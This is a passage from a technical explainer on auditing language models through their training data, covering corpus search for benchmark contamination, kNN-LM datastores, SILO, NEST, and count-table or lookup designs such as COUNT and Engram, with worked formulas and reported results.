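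The study's best test compares the two models on the same sentences, which can be common in OLMo 2's training data and rare in Pythia's, or the reverse. Sentences from *Moby Dick*, for example, had about a hundred copies in OLMo 2's data and ten in Pythia's. If copies leave a trace, each model should have a relatively lower loss on the sentences that are more common in its own corpus. The study measured this for 747 sentences and compared each one only with others from the same novel, because one model might be better at predicting Melville overall.

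The rank correlation between the difference in copies and the difference in loss was −0.08 for models with about 7 billion parameters, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship and 0 none, so it accounts for less than 1% of the variation. For models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, it was −0.07 and not statistically significant. The famous lines can't show whether copies lower the loss, because they are common in both corpora, and a low loss could come from the copies or from whatever else makes a famous line easy to predict.

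For an ordinary sentence and models of this size, the loss gives almost no evidence of whether the sentence was in the training data, so it can't replace searching the corpus. A count of 50 shows that the developer collected 50 copies, but the model may still predict that sentence no better than one it never saw. This is a small study of English fiction, with only twelve famous lines. Larger models memorise more, and a test that combines many sentences from one document might do better than a test of single sentences.

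### Test questions in web text

Counting works best for questions about the corpus itself. AI developers compare models on *benchmarks*, standard sets of questions, and the scores are hard to interpret if the training data contained those questions, a problem called *contamination*. Exact search suits benchmark questions because their wording is fixed and they are usually long enough not to match by accident.

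Xu and colleagues used infini-gram mini to check up to 1,000 entries from each of 24 benchmarks. They cut every entry into overlapping pieces of 50 characters, with a new piece starting at each word, and searched the corpus for each piece. They counted an entry as contaminated if at least 80% of its pieces occurred in the corpus. An entry can therefore still count as contaminated when a small difference, such as a changed punctuation mark, would make a search for the whole entry return zero.

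| Benchmark | The Pile (text up to 2020) | DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | Common Crawl, January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (school and professional exams) | 13.2% | 27.7% | 13.5% |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 1.4% | 32.6% | 11.9% |
| SQuAD (reading comprehension) | 2.8% | 40.1% | 2.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 10.0% |
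| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The AIME figures offer a simple check on the method. The first two corpora predate the 2024 competition, so they cannot contain its questions, and the search found none. The 10% in the third corpus is three questions out of 30. The SQuAD figure counts passages, not questions, because the team looked up only the passage for reading tests. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a web corpus unsurprisingly contains many of them.

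The team then had a language model read the matching documents and sort the entries flagged as contaminated. In DCLM-baseline, the correct answer appeared with the question in about 85% of cases and was missing in 11%. Another 1% were false alarms, usually very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which also appears in a page of unrelated sample sentences. Exact search misses reworded or translated questions, so the true contamination rates are probably higher than those in the table.

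The counts do not show how much contamination raises a score. Bordt and Pawelczyk measured this by inserting benchmark questions with their correct answers into the training data. The model's accuracy rose by about one percentage point on questions repeated four times and by 19 points on questions repeated 144 times. The model had evidently forgotten much of the text that appeared only a few times. A contamination rate of 27.7% is therefore a good reason to distrust a score, but you can't tell from it how many points to subtract, because the effect also depends on how many copies of each question were in the training data.

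### Ruling out copying

A zero count is most useful when the text is so strange that a near-duplicate is hardly more likely than an exact copy. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, designed tasks with this property. They described invented languages to several models and asked them to write or translate in these languages without any examples. In one language, digits stand for words and grammatical endings ("eight" is "cat" and "nine" is "to be"), and the model must translate two sentences about a happy cat and a sad father. In another, part of the correct answer is "Mary gjyqazkjx". Some models answered each of these tasks exactly right.

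To test whether the models could have copied the answers, the team searched eight corpora, including OLMo 2's training data, for the answers and for distinctive phrases from the instructions. The searches found none of the answers in any corpus. The only distinctive phrase they found was a paraphrase of the rule that zero marks the boundary between words, which occurred up to four times in unrelated contexts. The team confirmed that the searches worked by also looking for common phrases, such as "natural language processing", which occurs about 2.1 million times in OLMo 2's data.

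The team also checked whether the model could have copied the answers in pieces. The longest ending of the second answer that occurs in OLMo 2's data is "tojx.", so the model could not have taken the answer from a slightly different version of the same sentence. The team then gave 12 versions of the two sets of instructions to the ∞-gram model, which predicts from the longest matching context. Its most probable next token was never the right one for that position, though with one shortened version it was a token that belongs elsewhere in the correct answer. Exact matches with the corpus therefore don't explain the answers.

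Zimmerman and colleagues acknowledge that such checks cannot prove the models never saw the tasks. The evidence is stronger for OLMo, the only model they tested with public training data, than for GPT-4o, Qwen and Llama. For those three, the zero counts come from corpora that other developers assembled, and the case against copying depends mainly on how unlikely it is that anyone had ever written such sentences.

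## Language models that consult stored examples

Infini-gram and similar search engines run separately from a language model and do not affect its output. Other designs use search to make the prediction, and the retrieved passages contribute part of each token's probability. An auditor can then list those passages and calculate how much each one contributed.

*Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) introduced the best-known of these designs, the *kNN-LM* ("kNN" stands for "k nearest neighbours"). It is based on the idea that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting what follows them. For example, someone who has never heard of *Bleak House* can still tell that "Dickens wrote" and "Dickens is the author of" should have nearly the same continuations.

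### From neighbours to a probability

A kNN-LM starts with an ordinary trained network and leaves it unchanged. The program runs the network over a corpus once and saves a *key* and a *value* at every position. The key is a list of 1,024 numbers that the network's last layer computes from the context, and the value is the token that came next. These pairs make up the *datastore*.

To predict a token, the network turns the current context into a list of the same kind, q. The program then finds the k entries with the closest keys, where the distance d is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. Khandelwal's team used k = 1,024. Each neighbour gets a weight of e⁻ᵈ, and the datastore's probability for a token w is the share of the total weight that belongs to neighbours with that token:

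$$P_{\text{store}}(w) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = w} e^{-d(k_i,\, q)}}{\sum_{i} e^{-d(k_i,\, q)}}$$

The program mixes this with the network's own prediction, using an *interpolation weight* λ between 0 and 1:

$$P(w) = \lambda\, P_{\text{store}}(w) + (1 - \lambda)\, P_{\text{network}}(w)$$

Suppose the search returns three neighbours at distances 0, 1 and 2, which carry the tokens A, B and A, and λ is 0.25:

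| Distance | Token | Weight | Share of total weight | Contribution to the final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 1.000 | 0.665 | 0.166 to A |
| 1 | B | 0.368 | 0.245 | 0.061 to B |
| 2 | A | 0.135 | 0.090 | 0.023 to A |

The datastore gives A a probability of 0.755. If the network gives it 0.40, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.755 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.489. An auditor can trace 39% of this probability to two named passages. The other 61% comes from the *parametric part* of the model, its learned weights, which the auditor can't trace this way.

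If a developer deletes the nearest entry, the search returns the next-closest one in its place. Suppose the replacement is at distance 3 and carries B. The datastore's probability for A then falls to 0.245 and the mixture's to 0.361. The mixture's drop of 0.128 is smaller than the deleted entry's contribution of 0.166, just as removing the recipe book lowered the probability of "salt" by less than the book had contributed.

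An unsmoothed n-gram model is a special case of the same formula. It results when stored contexts that share the current context's last n − 1 tokens are at distance 0, all others are infinitely far away, and k is large enough to include every match. Each match then has a weight of 1, and the datastore's probability is the ratio of counts. The kNN-LM replaces this all-or-nothing match with a learned degree of similarity.

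### What the datastore adds

Khandelwal and colleagues tested the design on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles with 103 million tokens, using a network of 247 million parameters. The datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, even though it held only text the network had already trained on. Mixing the network with an n-gram model instead lowered perplexity by only about 0.2, so most of the improvement requires learned similarity.

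In one of their examples, a test article about a New Zealand rugby team contains the phrase "impact on the development". After "impact on the", the network gives "development" a probability of 0.124. Several stored contexts also end in "impact on the", but some continue with "district" or "game". The search gives 99.8% of the weight to a passage about the captain of the same team, which continues with "development". With λ = 0.25, the best setting on this corpus, the final probability is 0.34, and about 73% of it comes from that one passage.

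The datastore helped most with rare patterns such as names, facts and near-duplicate sentences. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (2026) adds datastores to two GPT-2 models to test whether stored examples help with the grammar of rare words.

A datastore can also replace training on additional text. A network trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59, and one trained on about 3 billion tokens had 15.17. When the first network consulted a datastore of the 3 billion tokens, it reached 13.73 without training on them. Text kept out of the weights is much easier to remove, which matters for auditing. The best λ also rises when the datastore helps more. It was 0.65 when a network trained on Wikipedia consulted a datastore of books, so the datastore supplied most of the mixture.

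Consulting the training text a second time helps a surprising amount. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (Xu, Alon and Neubig, 2023) found that much of the gain does not depend on the stored passages. The researchers replaced the datastore with a second output layer of ordinary trained weights, which reads the same list of numbers the keys come from. Mixing in this layer recovered about 55% of the improvement. A developer who only wants lower perplexity can get about half the benefit from a component that nobody can trace to passages.

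### How much an auditor can check

Language models that consult stored examples regain the six properties of counting models only in part. They regain *provenance* for the datastore's share of a prediction if the developer records which document each entry came from, because an entry's key and token don't identify the document. The *split into contributions* is exact for the same share.

As with counts, a passage can contribute to an output without supporting it. In another example from Khandelwal and colleagues, the test text says that the singer Éva Gauthier first performed in an opera in 1909, in Bizet's *Carmen*. The neighbour with the largest weight on "Carmen" is about Gustav Mahler adding Bizet's opera to a theatre's programme. That passage raised the probability of the right word but contains no evidence about Gauthier.

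The weights are also only as meaningful as the distances, which come from a network trained on the whole corpus. An auditor can check that a passage at distance 1 got e times the weight of a passage at distance 2, but would have to explain the network's parameters, which depend on every training document, to explain why the distances are 1 and 2. Small differences in distance matter a great deal, because a gap of 10 changes the weight by a factor of about 22,000.

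The search also complicates auditing because it is approximate. Comparing each query with 103 million keys would be slow, so the program sorts the keys into 4,096 clusters and looks only in the 32 closest to the query. It can miss the true nearest neighbour if that entry is in another cluster. Xu and colleagues still found that approximate search gave better predictions than exact search, with a perplexity of 19.174 against 19.735. They suspect that the imprecision keeps the datastore from fitting the training text too closely. Developers therefore have little reason to switch to exact search. An auditor who reruns a prediction with exact search may get a different list of passages from the one that produced the output, and so needs the original index or a log of the neighbours.

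The distances show how much evidence there is, but the probability does not. Three neighbours at distances 100, 101 and 102 give A the same probability, 0.755, as neighbours at 0, 1 and 2, because only the differences between distances affect the result. An auditor who sees only the percentages could mistake three barely related passages for close matches.

A zero probability from the datastore proves very little, because it means only that none of the 1,024 neighbours carried the token, and millions of other entries might. The network's contribution to the mixture is always above zero, so the combined probability is too.

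*Recomputation* and *exact deletion* work for the datastore's share of a prediction, since a developer can remove a document's entries and run the search again. Strictly, the developer should also rebuild the index, because the program places the clusters using a sample of the keys. Building the index took roughly two hours on one processor for 103 million entries. But the network in the WikiText-103 experiment had trained on the same documents, so deleting one from the datastore does not remove its influence on the network's own predictions or on the keys of the remaining entries.

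### Keeping removable text out of the weights

*SILO Language Models* (Min, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using different text for the network and the datastores. The team trained a network of 1.3 billion parameters on public-domain documents and permissively licensed material, mostly code. They put copyrighted books, news, private emails and clinical notes only into datastores of up to a billion tokens, one for each kind of text. A developer can delete any of these documents from its datastore without retraining the network.

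Without a datastore, the network had an average perplexity of 19.0 on eight kinds of text, mostly unlike its training data. Adding datastores lowered this to 12.0, close to the 11.3 of a similarly sized Pythia model, whose training data includes a lot of restricted text. This comparison assumes the developer has a datastore of the right kind for each test.

Min's team tested deletion on the seven *Harry Potter* novels. They measured perplexity on each novel in turn, with and without the other six in the datastore. The novel being tested was never in the datastore.

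| Model | Average perplexity on the seven novels |
|---|---|
| SILO network alone | 17.4 |
| With a datastore of other books, but no *Harry Potter* | 16.5 |
| With a datastore that includes the other six novels | 12.9 |
| Pythia, trained on the Pile | 10.1 |

Leaving out the novels removed 3.6 of the 4.5 points gained from the datastore, and the remaining 0.9 came from other books. One passage in the sixth novel mentions a mass breakout from "Azkaban", the wizards' prison. The model gave that word a high probability because it retrieved a sentence from the fourth novel about a character who was sent there without a trial. If a developer deletes the fourth novel from the datastore, that sentence can no longer affect the prediction.

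Min and colleagues write that deleted data is guaranteed not to contribute to any prediction. This is true of the datastore by construction, and the *Harry Potter* test shows that deletion also has a large practical effect. The guarantee holds for the whole system only if the network never trained on the text. Permissively licensed files can quote restricted works, and Jha and colleagues found song lyrics in a Python file. The developer also has to find every copy in the datastore, including long quotations in other books.

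The learned distances are less of an obstacle to deletion than they might seem. When Min's team computed the keys with Pythia, which had trained on a much wider range of text, predictions improved only slightly. Using Pythia's predictions in place of the network's in the mixture helped far more. A network can apparently recognise similar contexts in kinds of text it has hardly seen, so the developer doesn't need to train it on documents that someone may later want removed.

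SILO does not settle the legal questions. A developer may still need permission to put a book in a datastore, and the model can still copy from the book.

### Copying longer passages

A kNN-LM chooses each token separately, so consecutive words can come from unrelated documents. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Nearest Neighbor Speculative Decoding for LLM Generation and Attribution*, developed a system called NEST that copies longer stretches from one source. It works in four steps:

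1. A document search picks 40 passages from 33 million passages of Wikipedia. The program computes keys only for the tokens in these 40, so it doesn't have to store keys for the whole corpus.
2. The program finds the nearest keys and sets a new λ for each prediction, based on the ratio of the smallest distance to the largest. With the settings from one of the experiments, distances of 0, 1 and 2 would give the datastore 95% of the mixture, while 100, 101 and 102 would give it 0.1%. This corrects the kNN-LM's habit of treating the two cases alike.
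3. It picks a token from the mixture. If the datastore has enough weight, the program also takes the words that follow that token in the source passage, as a draft.
4. It checks the draft one token at a time and cuts it off at the first token it rejects.

The chance of accepting a copied token w is

$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{P(w)}{\gamma \cdot \max_{x} P(x)}\right)$$

where P is the mixture and γ controls how strict the check is. In the main experiments γ was 0.05, so a copied token always passes if it is at least a twentieth as probable as the most probable token. If the top candidate has a probability of 0.60, a copied token needs only 0.03 to be sure of acceptance, and one with 0.01 still has a one in three chance.

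Li's team tested NEST by having Meta's Llama 2 chat models answer questions and write short biographies. Between 33.2% and 95.5% of output tokens came directly from the corpus, depending on the model, task and settings, and the average copied stretch was between 3.0 and 27.9 tokens long. Copying also made the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters, generate text 1.8 times as fast, because the model can check several draft tokens at once. NEST raised the factuality score of this model's biographies from 34.2 to 41.6, though placing retrieved documents in the prompt raised it to 52.9.

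NEST gives an auditor better provenance than a search after the fact. OLMoTrace may find a thousand documents that contain a phrase, but NEST can record the one it copied from. Li and colleagues say that the reference for a statement is accurate because the text comes straight from the corpus, but this doesn't guarantee that the source supports the statement. The model can combine phrases from two pages into a claim found on neither, and a three-token stretch rarely contains a claim at all. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the output can still contain factual errors. The record also doesn't show that the passage made a difference, since the network might have written the same words without it.

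### Long texts and reasoning

Lower perplexity did not improve the text that the kNN-LM generated. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, added a datastore to a small GPT-2 model, which lowered its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They then had the model continue 5,000 Wikipedia excerpts with and without the datastore. Automatic measures of quality showed no consistent improvement. Three English teachers and editors compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the plain model 51% of the time. The sample is small, but it shows no sign of a benefit that matches the fall in perplexity.

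The datastore improved the prediction of only 42% of test tokens and made the rest slightly worse. Average perplexity still fell because some of the improvements were very large. In a long text, the many small losses can cancel out the few large gains. As the model generated more text, the datastore's predictions also became uncertain faster than the network's, probably because the model was searching with its own writing instead of a person's. An auditor can still compute each retrieved passage's contribution exactly, but late in a long answer the passages may have little to do with the subject.

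Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, tested larger models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with one datastore of 610 million tokens of general text and another of 200 million tokens from mathematics textbooks. Each datastore lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other. The models often did slightly better on simple tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, but usually did worse on tasks that require reasoning. With the general datastore, Llama 2's score on school mathematics problems fell from 14.8% to 12.1%.

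Some of the mistakes are easy to trace. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, one model correctly answered Tesco without the datastore and wrongly answered Asda with it. One neighbour was a news item with the words "Supermarket giant" just before "Asda". Another question required adding three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The model's neighbours included textbook passages about passwords and delivery routes that continued with "10", and it answered 10 instead of 11. An auditor can trace the wrong number to those passages, which would be very hard with an ordinary network, but deleting them would not teach the model to add.

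To check whether poor searches were to blame, Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their correct answers into the datastore, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours:

| Test | Llama 3 8B alone | With the answer among the neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (facts) | 23.6 | 46.4 |
| HotpotQA (combining two facts) | 25.1 | 49.9 |
| OpenBookQA (school science, multiple choice) | 55.8 | 95.6 |

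Better searches would clearly help, but on the first two tests the model still scored below 50 out of 100. A right answer among the neighbours can have less weight than a wrong one, and the network's share of the prediction can outweigh it. Geng's team caution that much larger datastores or base models might behave differently.

### Storage, and what replaces the datastore

Keys take up far more space than the text they come from. Xu and colleagues needed about 300 gigabytes for 150 million tokens, or 2 kilobytes per token, while infini-gram's index uses 7 bytes per token. At 2 kilobytes per token, a datastore for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens would need 2.9 petabytes. Compressing each key to 64 bytes, as Khandelwal's team did for their searches, would reduce this to about 90 terabytes, still nine times the size of infini-gram's index.

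Wei, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *MLP Memory*, solve the storage problem by training a second network to imitate the datastore. They first build a real datastore and record its prediction for every position in the corpus, leaving out the entry for that position so that the search can't simply find itself. The second network then learns to produce the same probabilities from the main network's internal numbers. Its loss combines two terms:

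$$L = \alpha\, \text{KL}\big(P_{\text{store}} \,\|\, P_{\text{memory}}\big) + (1-\alpha)\big(-\log P_{\text{memory}}(w)\big)$$

The first term measures how far the second network's prediction is from the datastore's probabilities, and the second term rewards the network for predicting the actual next token, w. The team set α to 0.4. After training, they discarded the datastore and mixed the second network's prediction with the main network's, using λ as before.

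For a corpus of 5 billion tokens, this replaced 40 terabytes of keys with 4 gigabytes of weights, and the model generated text six times as fast as a kNN-LM. It also did better on five question-answering tests, where Mistral 7B averaged 32.1 alone, 32.6 as a kNN-LM and 36.1 with the imitation. The comparison may somewhat favor the new method, because Wei's team tuned its λ for each task but fixed the kNN-LM's at 0.1.

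However, the imitation loses all the traceability that the datastore provided. The second network learns the probability of 0.755 that the neighbours gave A, but not which passages those neighbours were. Deleting a document again requires retraining, because its entries affected the probabilities that the second network learned to copy. Developers can therefore get the benefits that attract most of them (better predictions, less storage and faster output) without keeping the passages, so they have a reason to keep them only if they want traceability itself.

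Two designs from 2026 keep some link to the training text at this larger scale. The model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* finds the training text closest to its output by searching an index of about 11 billion pieces. Unlike a kNN-LM's datastore, this index isn't used for prediction, so deleting a piece from it changes the list of sources but not the output.

Ley, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Language Models*, put the link inside the predictor with a design called PRISM. In place of millions of stored examples, it learns a bank of *prototypes*, typically about a thousand in their small experiments. Each prototype is a list of numbers that training pulls towards a cluster of similar contexts. For each prediction, the model compares its final internal state with all the prototypes and keeps a few of the closest, such as 16. The scores of all the tokens are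 then an exact sum:

$$\text{scores} = W r + \sum_{i} a_i\, W p_i$$

Here pᵢ is an active prototype, aᵢ is its similarity to the current state, W is the output layer, and r is the part of the state that the prototypes don't capture. In a children's story about fixing something "with a little ___", one prototype raised the score of "bit", and its nearest training contexts contained similar phrases. Another raised the scores of "love" and "care", and its nearest contexts were about kindness and effort. Removing the prototypes from this small model raised the loss by about 8.1, while removing r raised it by only 0.6, so the model's predictions depended much more on the prototypes than on r.

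PRISM models of up to 1.6 billion parameters scored within 2.5 percentage points of ordinary networks on average, or better, so the design loses little performance. But the exact sum only covers contributions from prototypes. Each prototype is the centre of a cluster, and its contribution has no fixed division among the passages around it, so an auditor must again rely on similarity to trace it to particular passages. A developer can switch off a prototype to suppress an unwanted behaviour, but the documents that shaped it will still influence the rest of the network.

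## Language models that add count tables to a network

An auditor can list the neighbours behind a kNN-LM's prediction, but the weight of each neighbour depends on distances that a network learned. Counts involve no learned distances, and several designs combine a network with a table of n-gram statistics. What an auditor can trace depends on what the table holds and where it enters the prediction. Suppose the text so far ends in "add a pinch of":

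| Design | What the model looks up | Where it enters the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Counts mixed into the output | "salt" follows in 30 of 100 cases | The final probabilities |
| Counts fed into the network | "salt" has a score of 0.30 | The input to the first layer |
| Learned vectors | Lists of numbers that training has adjusted | Layers inside the network |

### Counts mixed into the output

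Liu and colleagues mixed several networks with the ∞-gram model, which predicts from the longest context that occurs in a corpus. They used the kNN-LM formula, with the ∞-gram's probability in place of the datastore's. The interpolation weight λ has one value for contexts with a single continuation in the corpus and another for all others, because single continuations are more often right. They tuned both values on validation text.

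If a context has only one distinct continuation in the training text, the count table might get a weight λ of 0.4. Say such a context occurs three times, and the network gives the token that follows it a probability of 0.20. The mixture then gives that token a probability of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.52. An auditor can trace 0.40 of this, or 77%, to the three passages and check the count-based estimate with one division, 3/3. The other 0.12 comes from the network's weights. Deleting a document can change λ as well as the count, since a context with two continuations may be left with one, but a developer can still recompute the part that comes from the counts exactly.

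A perfect model would have a perplexity of 1, so the team measured how much of the distance to 1 the counts removed:

$$\text{relative gain} = 1 - \frac{\text{perplexity of the mixture} - 1}{\text{perplexity of the network} - 1}$$

For Llama 2 70B, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 3.95. The relative gain, which subtracts 1 from each perplexity first, is 1 − 2.95/3.65 = 19%. The ordinary percentage reduction is 15%. The relative gain is always larger, and the difference is bigger when perplexity is already low.

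| Network | Corpus counted | Test text | Alone | Mixed | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | The Pile and RedPajama | The Pile | 4.65 | 3.95 | 19% |
| Llama 2 13B | The Pile and RedPajama | The Pile | 5.43 | 4.42 | 23% |
| GPT-2 1.6B | The Pile | The Pile | 14.61 | 9.93 | 34% |
| GPT-Neo 1.3B | The Pile | The Pile | 8.61 | 7.36 | 16% |
| SILO, public-domain version | The Pile | Enron emails | 15.71 | 4.85 | 73% |

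With counts, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did better than the 70-billion-parameter one without them. The counts helped GPT-2 about twice as much as GPT-Neo, probably because GPT-Neo had already trained on the Pile. They helped most when the network had seen nothing like the test text. The version of SILO tested on Enron emails had trained only on public-domain documents, while the Pile contains other Enron emails. This is also the best case for an auditor, because most of what the model can predict about such emails comes from text a developer can list and delete.

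Lower perplexity again did not mean better writing. Liu and colleagues note that in preliminary experiments, mixing did not seem to help open-ended generation and could even harm it. The ∞-gram sometimes predicts an irrelevant token, and the text then goes off topic. In the example above, the single continuation gets a probability of at least 0.40 even if the network assigns it almost none. They concluded that the mixture was not ready to replace neural models.

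An auditor can trace a share of the final probability to the counts only because the formula adds two terms. Magnusson and colleagues also tested a version that multiplies the network's probability for each token by the count-based score raised to the power 0.1, then rescales the results. If the score for "salt" is ten times the score for "sugar", this version multiplies the network's odds of "salt" against "sugar" by 10^0.1, or about 1.26. An auditor can calculate that factor exactly, but cannot attribute any share of the final probability to the counts.

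#### The Parameter Golf contest

Mixing in counts also appeared to work well in Parameter Golf, a contest that OpenAI opened in March 2026. Entrants had to train a language model in under ten minutes on eight graphics processors and fit its code and compressed weights into 16 megabytes. The score was the average number of bits the model needed to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower was better. Over six weeks, the best verified score fell from 1.2244 to 1.058.

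In *Parameter Golf*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) searched the descriptions of 1,430 scored entries for 84 techniques. The 28 entries that used n-gram backoff scored 0.180 better on average than the rest, the largest difference for any technique. But good entries tend to combine many techniques, so they repeated the comparison among the 429 best entries, those that scored below 1.10. Most techniques' advantages shrank to around zero, but n-gram backoff kept an advantage of 0.080 (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.10).

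This evidence is weaker than it looks. Every entry in the smaller group scored below 1.10, so an advantage of 0.080 puts the average n-gram entry below 1.02, which is better than the best verified score. The result must therefore depend heavily on scores that entrants reported themselves. Paudel and Sheshappanavar excluded 48 entries with scores below 0.9 because they suspected test data had leaked into them, but a smaller leak could have produced a score above that cutoff. They also caution that their comparison is observational, since nobody reran the entries with and without the counts.

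### Counting within the prompt

In 218 of the contest entries, the counts came from recently seen text. *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-Head Ngram Models* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2024) had already introduced Induction-Gram, a model that combines this idea with infini-gram. It is named after induction heads, parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what came next.

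In one of their examples, a prompt mentions a conference on "learning representations" and another on "deep learning", and ends with "I chose international conference on". In the corpus, 18 of 30 matches continue with "information". In the prompt, one match continues with "learning" and one with "deep".

A prompt is too short to contain many long exact matches, so Induction-Gram can also use approximate ones. A small network of three or four layers turns each stretch of the prompt into an embedding. Kim's team trained it to give two stretches similar embeddings if a large language model would predict similar next tokens after them. Each similarity serves as a fractional count. In the example, one earlier passage adds 0.98 to the count for "learning" and another adds 0.76 to the count for "deep".

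For each token, the program uses the longest exact match, whether in the corpus or in the prompt, if it exceeds a threshold of eight or nine tokens. Otherwise it uses the approximate matches. The table shows how often each model's top guess was right, with the Pile's training set as the corpus:

| Test text | Infini-gram | Induction-Gram | Llama 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BabyLM, a small English corpus | 33.5% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
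| FineWeb, a collection of web pages | 39.3% | 38.0% | 57.1% |
| The Pile's validation set | 49.2% | 50.3% | 64.4% |

The prompt helped a great deal on BabyLM, which differs most from the Pile, but made little difference elsewhere. Llama 2 was well ahead on all three.

Induction-Gram is not completely interpretable, although Kim and colleagues describe it that way. An auditor can read every matching passage in the prompt and see its weight, but the weights of the approximate matches come from a network, like the distances in a kNN-LM. Most predictions probably depend on those weights, because infini-gram's median match on the Pile was only six tokens long. Because the passages come from the prompt, an auditor can use them to show that the user supplied a phrase, but not to trace it to a training document.

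### Counts fed into the network

Magnusson and colleagues' system, COUNT, gives the counts to the network as input, and the network learns during training how to use them. The team counted n-grams in Dolma 3, the pretraining corpus of Ai2's Olmo 3 models, and scored them with Stupid Backoff, the method from Google's translation system. Their main table has a row for every context of one to six tokens that occurs at least 265 times. Each row lists up to 32 of the most frequent next tokens with their scores. The table takes up 797 gigabytes of a server's ordinary memory, which is much cheaper than memory on a graphics processor.

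At each position, the program does the following:

1. It finds the rows for the longest endings of the context, up to six of them.
2. It takes the eight highest-scoring next tokens from each row.
3. It multiplies each token's score by that token's vector in the network's output layer, adds up the results, and averages over the rows.
4. It adds this average to the embedding of the current token before the first layer.

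As a formula, with e for the current token's embedding, J for the number of rows, S for the scores and B for the output vectors:

$$\text{input} = e + \frac{1}{J} \sum_{j=1}^{J} \sum_{k} S(w_k \mid h_j)\, B[w_k]$$

If "salt" scores 0.30 after "add a pinch of" and "sugar" scores 0.10, that row supplies 0.30 times the vector for "salt", 0.10 times the vector for "sugar", and six smaller terms, all added together. The network uses the same vectors to score tokens at the end, so COUNT adds no parameters.

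The team trained networks with 60 million to 1 billion parameters. Ordinary transformers would have needed 46–89% more computation to reach the same loss on general text, and 6–56% more to predict the answers to a set of test tasks equally well. Feeding the counts into the network helped more than mixing them into the output of an ordinary transformer.

A developer can change the table without retraining the network. When the team gave a table of counts from mathematical, biomedical or legal text a quarter of the weight, the average loss on tasks in that field fell. Accuracy rose on average in mathematics and law, but the biomedical results were mixed. When the team replaced the main table with smaller ones that took up less than a tenth of the storage, a billion-parameter model still beat an ordinary transformer.

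#### Numbers without documents

An auditor can see exactly which rows COUNT used and what was in them. Magnusson and colleagues point out that people can read, correct or extend these rows directly, though their experiments replaced or blended whole tables and did not test corrections to single rows. An auditor can measure a row's exact effect on the trained network's prediction by changing the row and running the prediction once more.

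But the counts' contribution to the probability cannot be separated out. In the billion-parameter model, the vector passes through 16 layers, where it interacts with the rest of the context. The network also trained on the corpus that supplied the counts, so removing a document from the table does not remove its influence on the weights. The same is true of removing one from a kNN-LM's datastore.

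The table doesn't identify documents either. Magnusson and colleagues describe it as "an aggregate statistic rather than a corpus" and present this as an advantage for people who cannot release their text. A score of 0.30 could come from a hundred cookbooks or from one recipe on a hundred copied pages. To tell these apart, an auditor needs the corpus or an index of it.

The finished table also differs from a complete count table in other ways. Most rare contexts have no row, so a missing entry does not prove that a phrase was absent from the counted text. Each row gives scores but not the number of occurrences behind them. The program also rounds the logarithm of each score to one of 256 levels. If the smallest score were one in a million, neighbouring levels would differ by about 6%, and removing a typical document would not change the table. A developer who wants exact deletion has to keep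 the original counts and rebuild the table from them.

Keeping counts for rarer sequences would help an auditor but could expose private text. Magnusson and colleagues warn that counts for long, rare contexts can reveal fragments of the source. The minimum count for a context is eight in their legal table and four in their mathematical table.

One variation could keep the link to documents. Magnusson and colleagues describe contest entries and unpublished experiments in which a program retrieves fewer than a hundred matching passages from the training data at each position and feeds their continuations into the network. If a developer logged those passages, the auditor would at least know where the network's extra input came from.

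### Learned vectors looked up by n-gram

Other designs keep the lookup but drop the counts. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek built with Peking University. Engram first merges tokens that differ only in features such as capitalisation. At each position, it then looks up the last two tokens and the last three, using *hash functions*, fixed rules that turn any n-gram into a table row number. It has eight hash functions for pairs and eight for triples, each with its own table, and joins the 16 rows into one vector.

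A *gate* then compares this vector with the network's current state and multiplies the vector by a number between 0 and 1. The gate can suppress a vector that doesn't suit the context, because "Apple" might require different information in a text about fruit than in a text about phones. The scaled vector goes into the network at two of its 30 layers.

The rows of Engram's tables hold parameters that the developer trains along with the rest of the network. A model with 26.7 billion parameters, 5.7 billion of them in the tables, scored 60.4% on MMLU, a set of exam questions. A model with the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, but no tables, scored 57.4%. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the model with tables scored 55.9% and the one without scored 50.9%.

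Large developers have taken up the idea. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a released model with 196 billion Engram parameters and 552 billion others, and *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies similar gated tables for the Qwen models.

#### Why the rows are not readable

An auditor can work out from the text alone which rows Engram used, as with a count table. But an Engram row is a list of numbers that has no meaning apart from the layers trained with it, so the auditor can't read it like a row in COUNT, which contains "salt" and 0.30.

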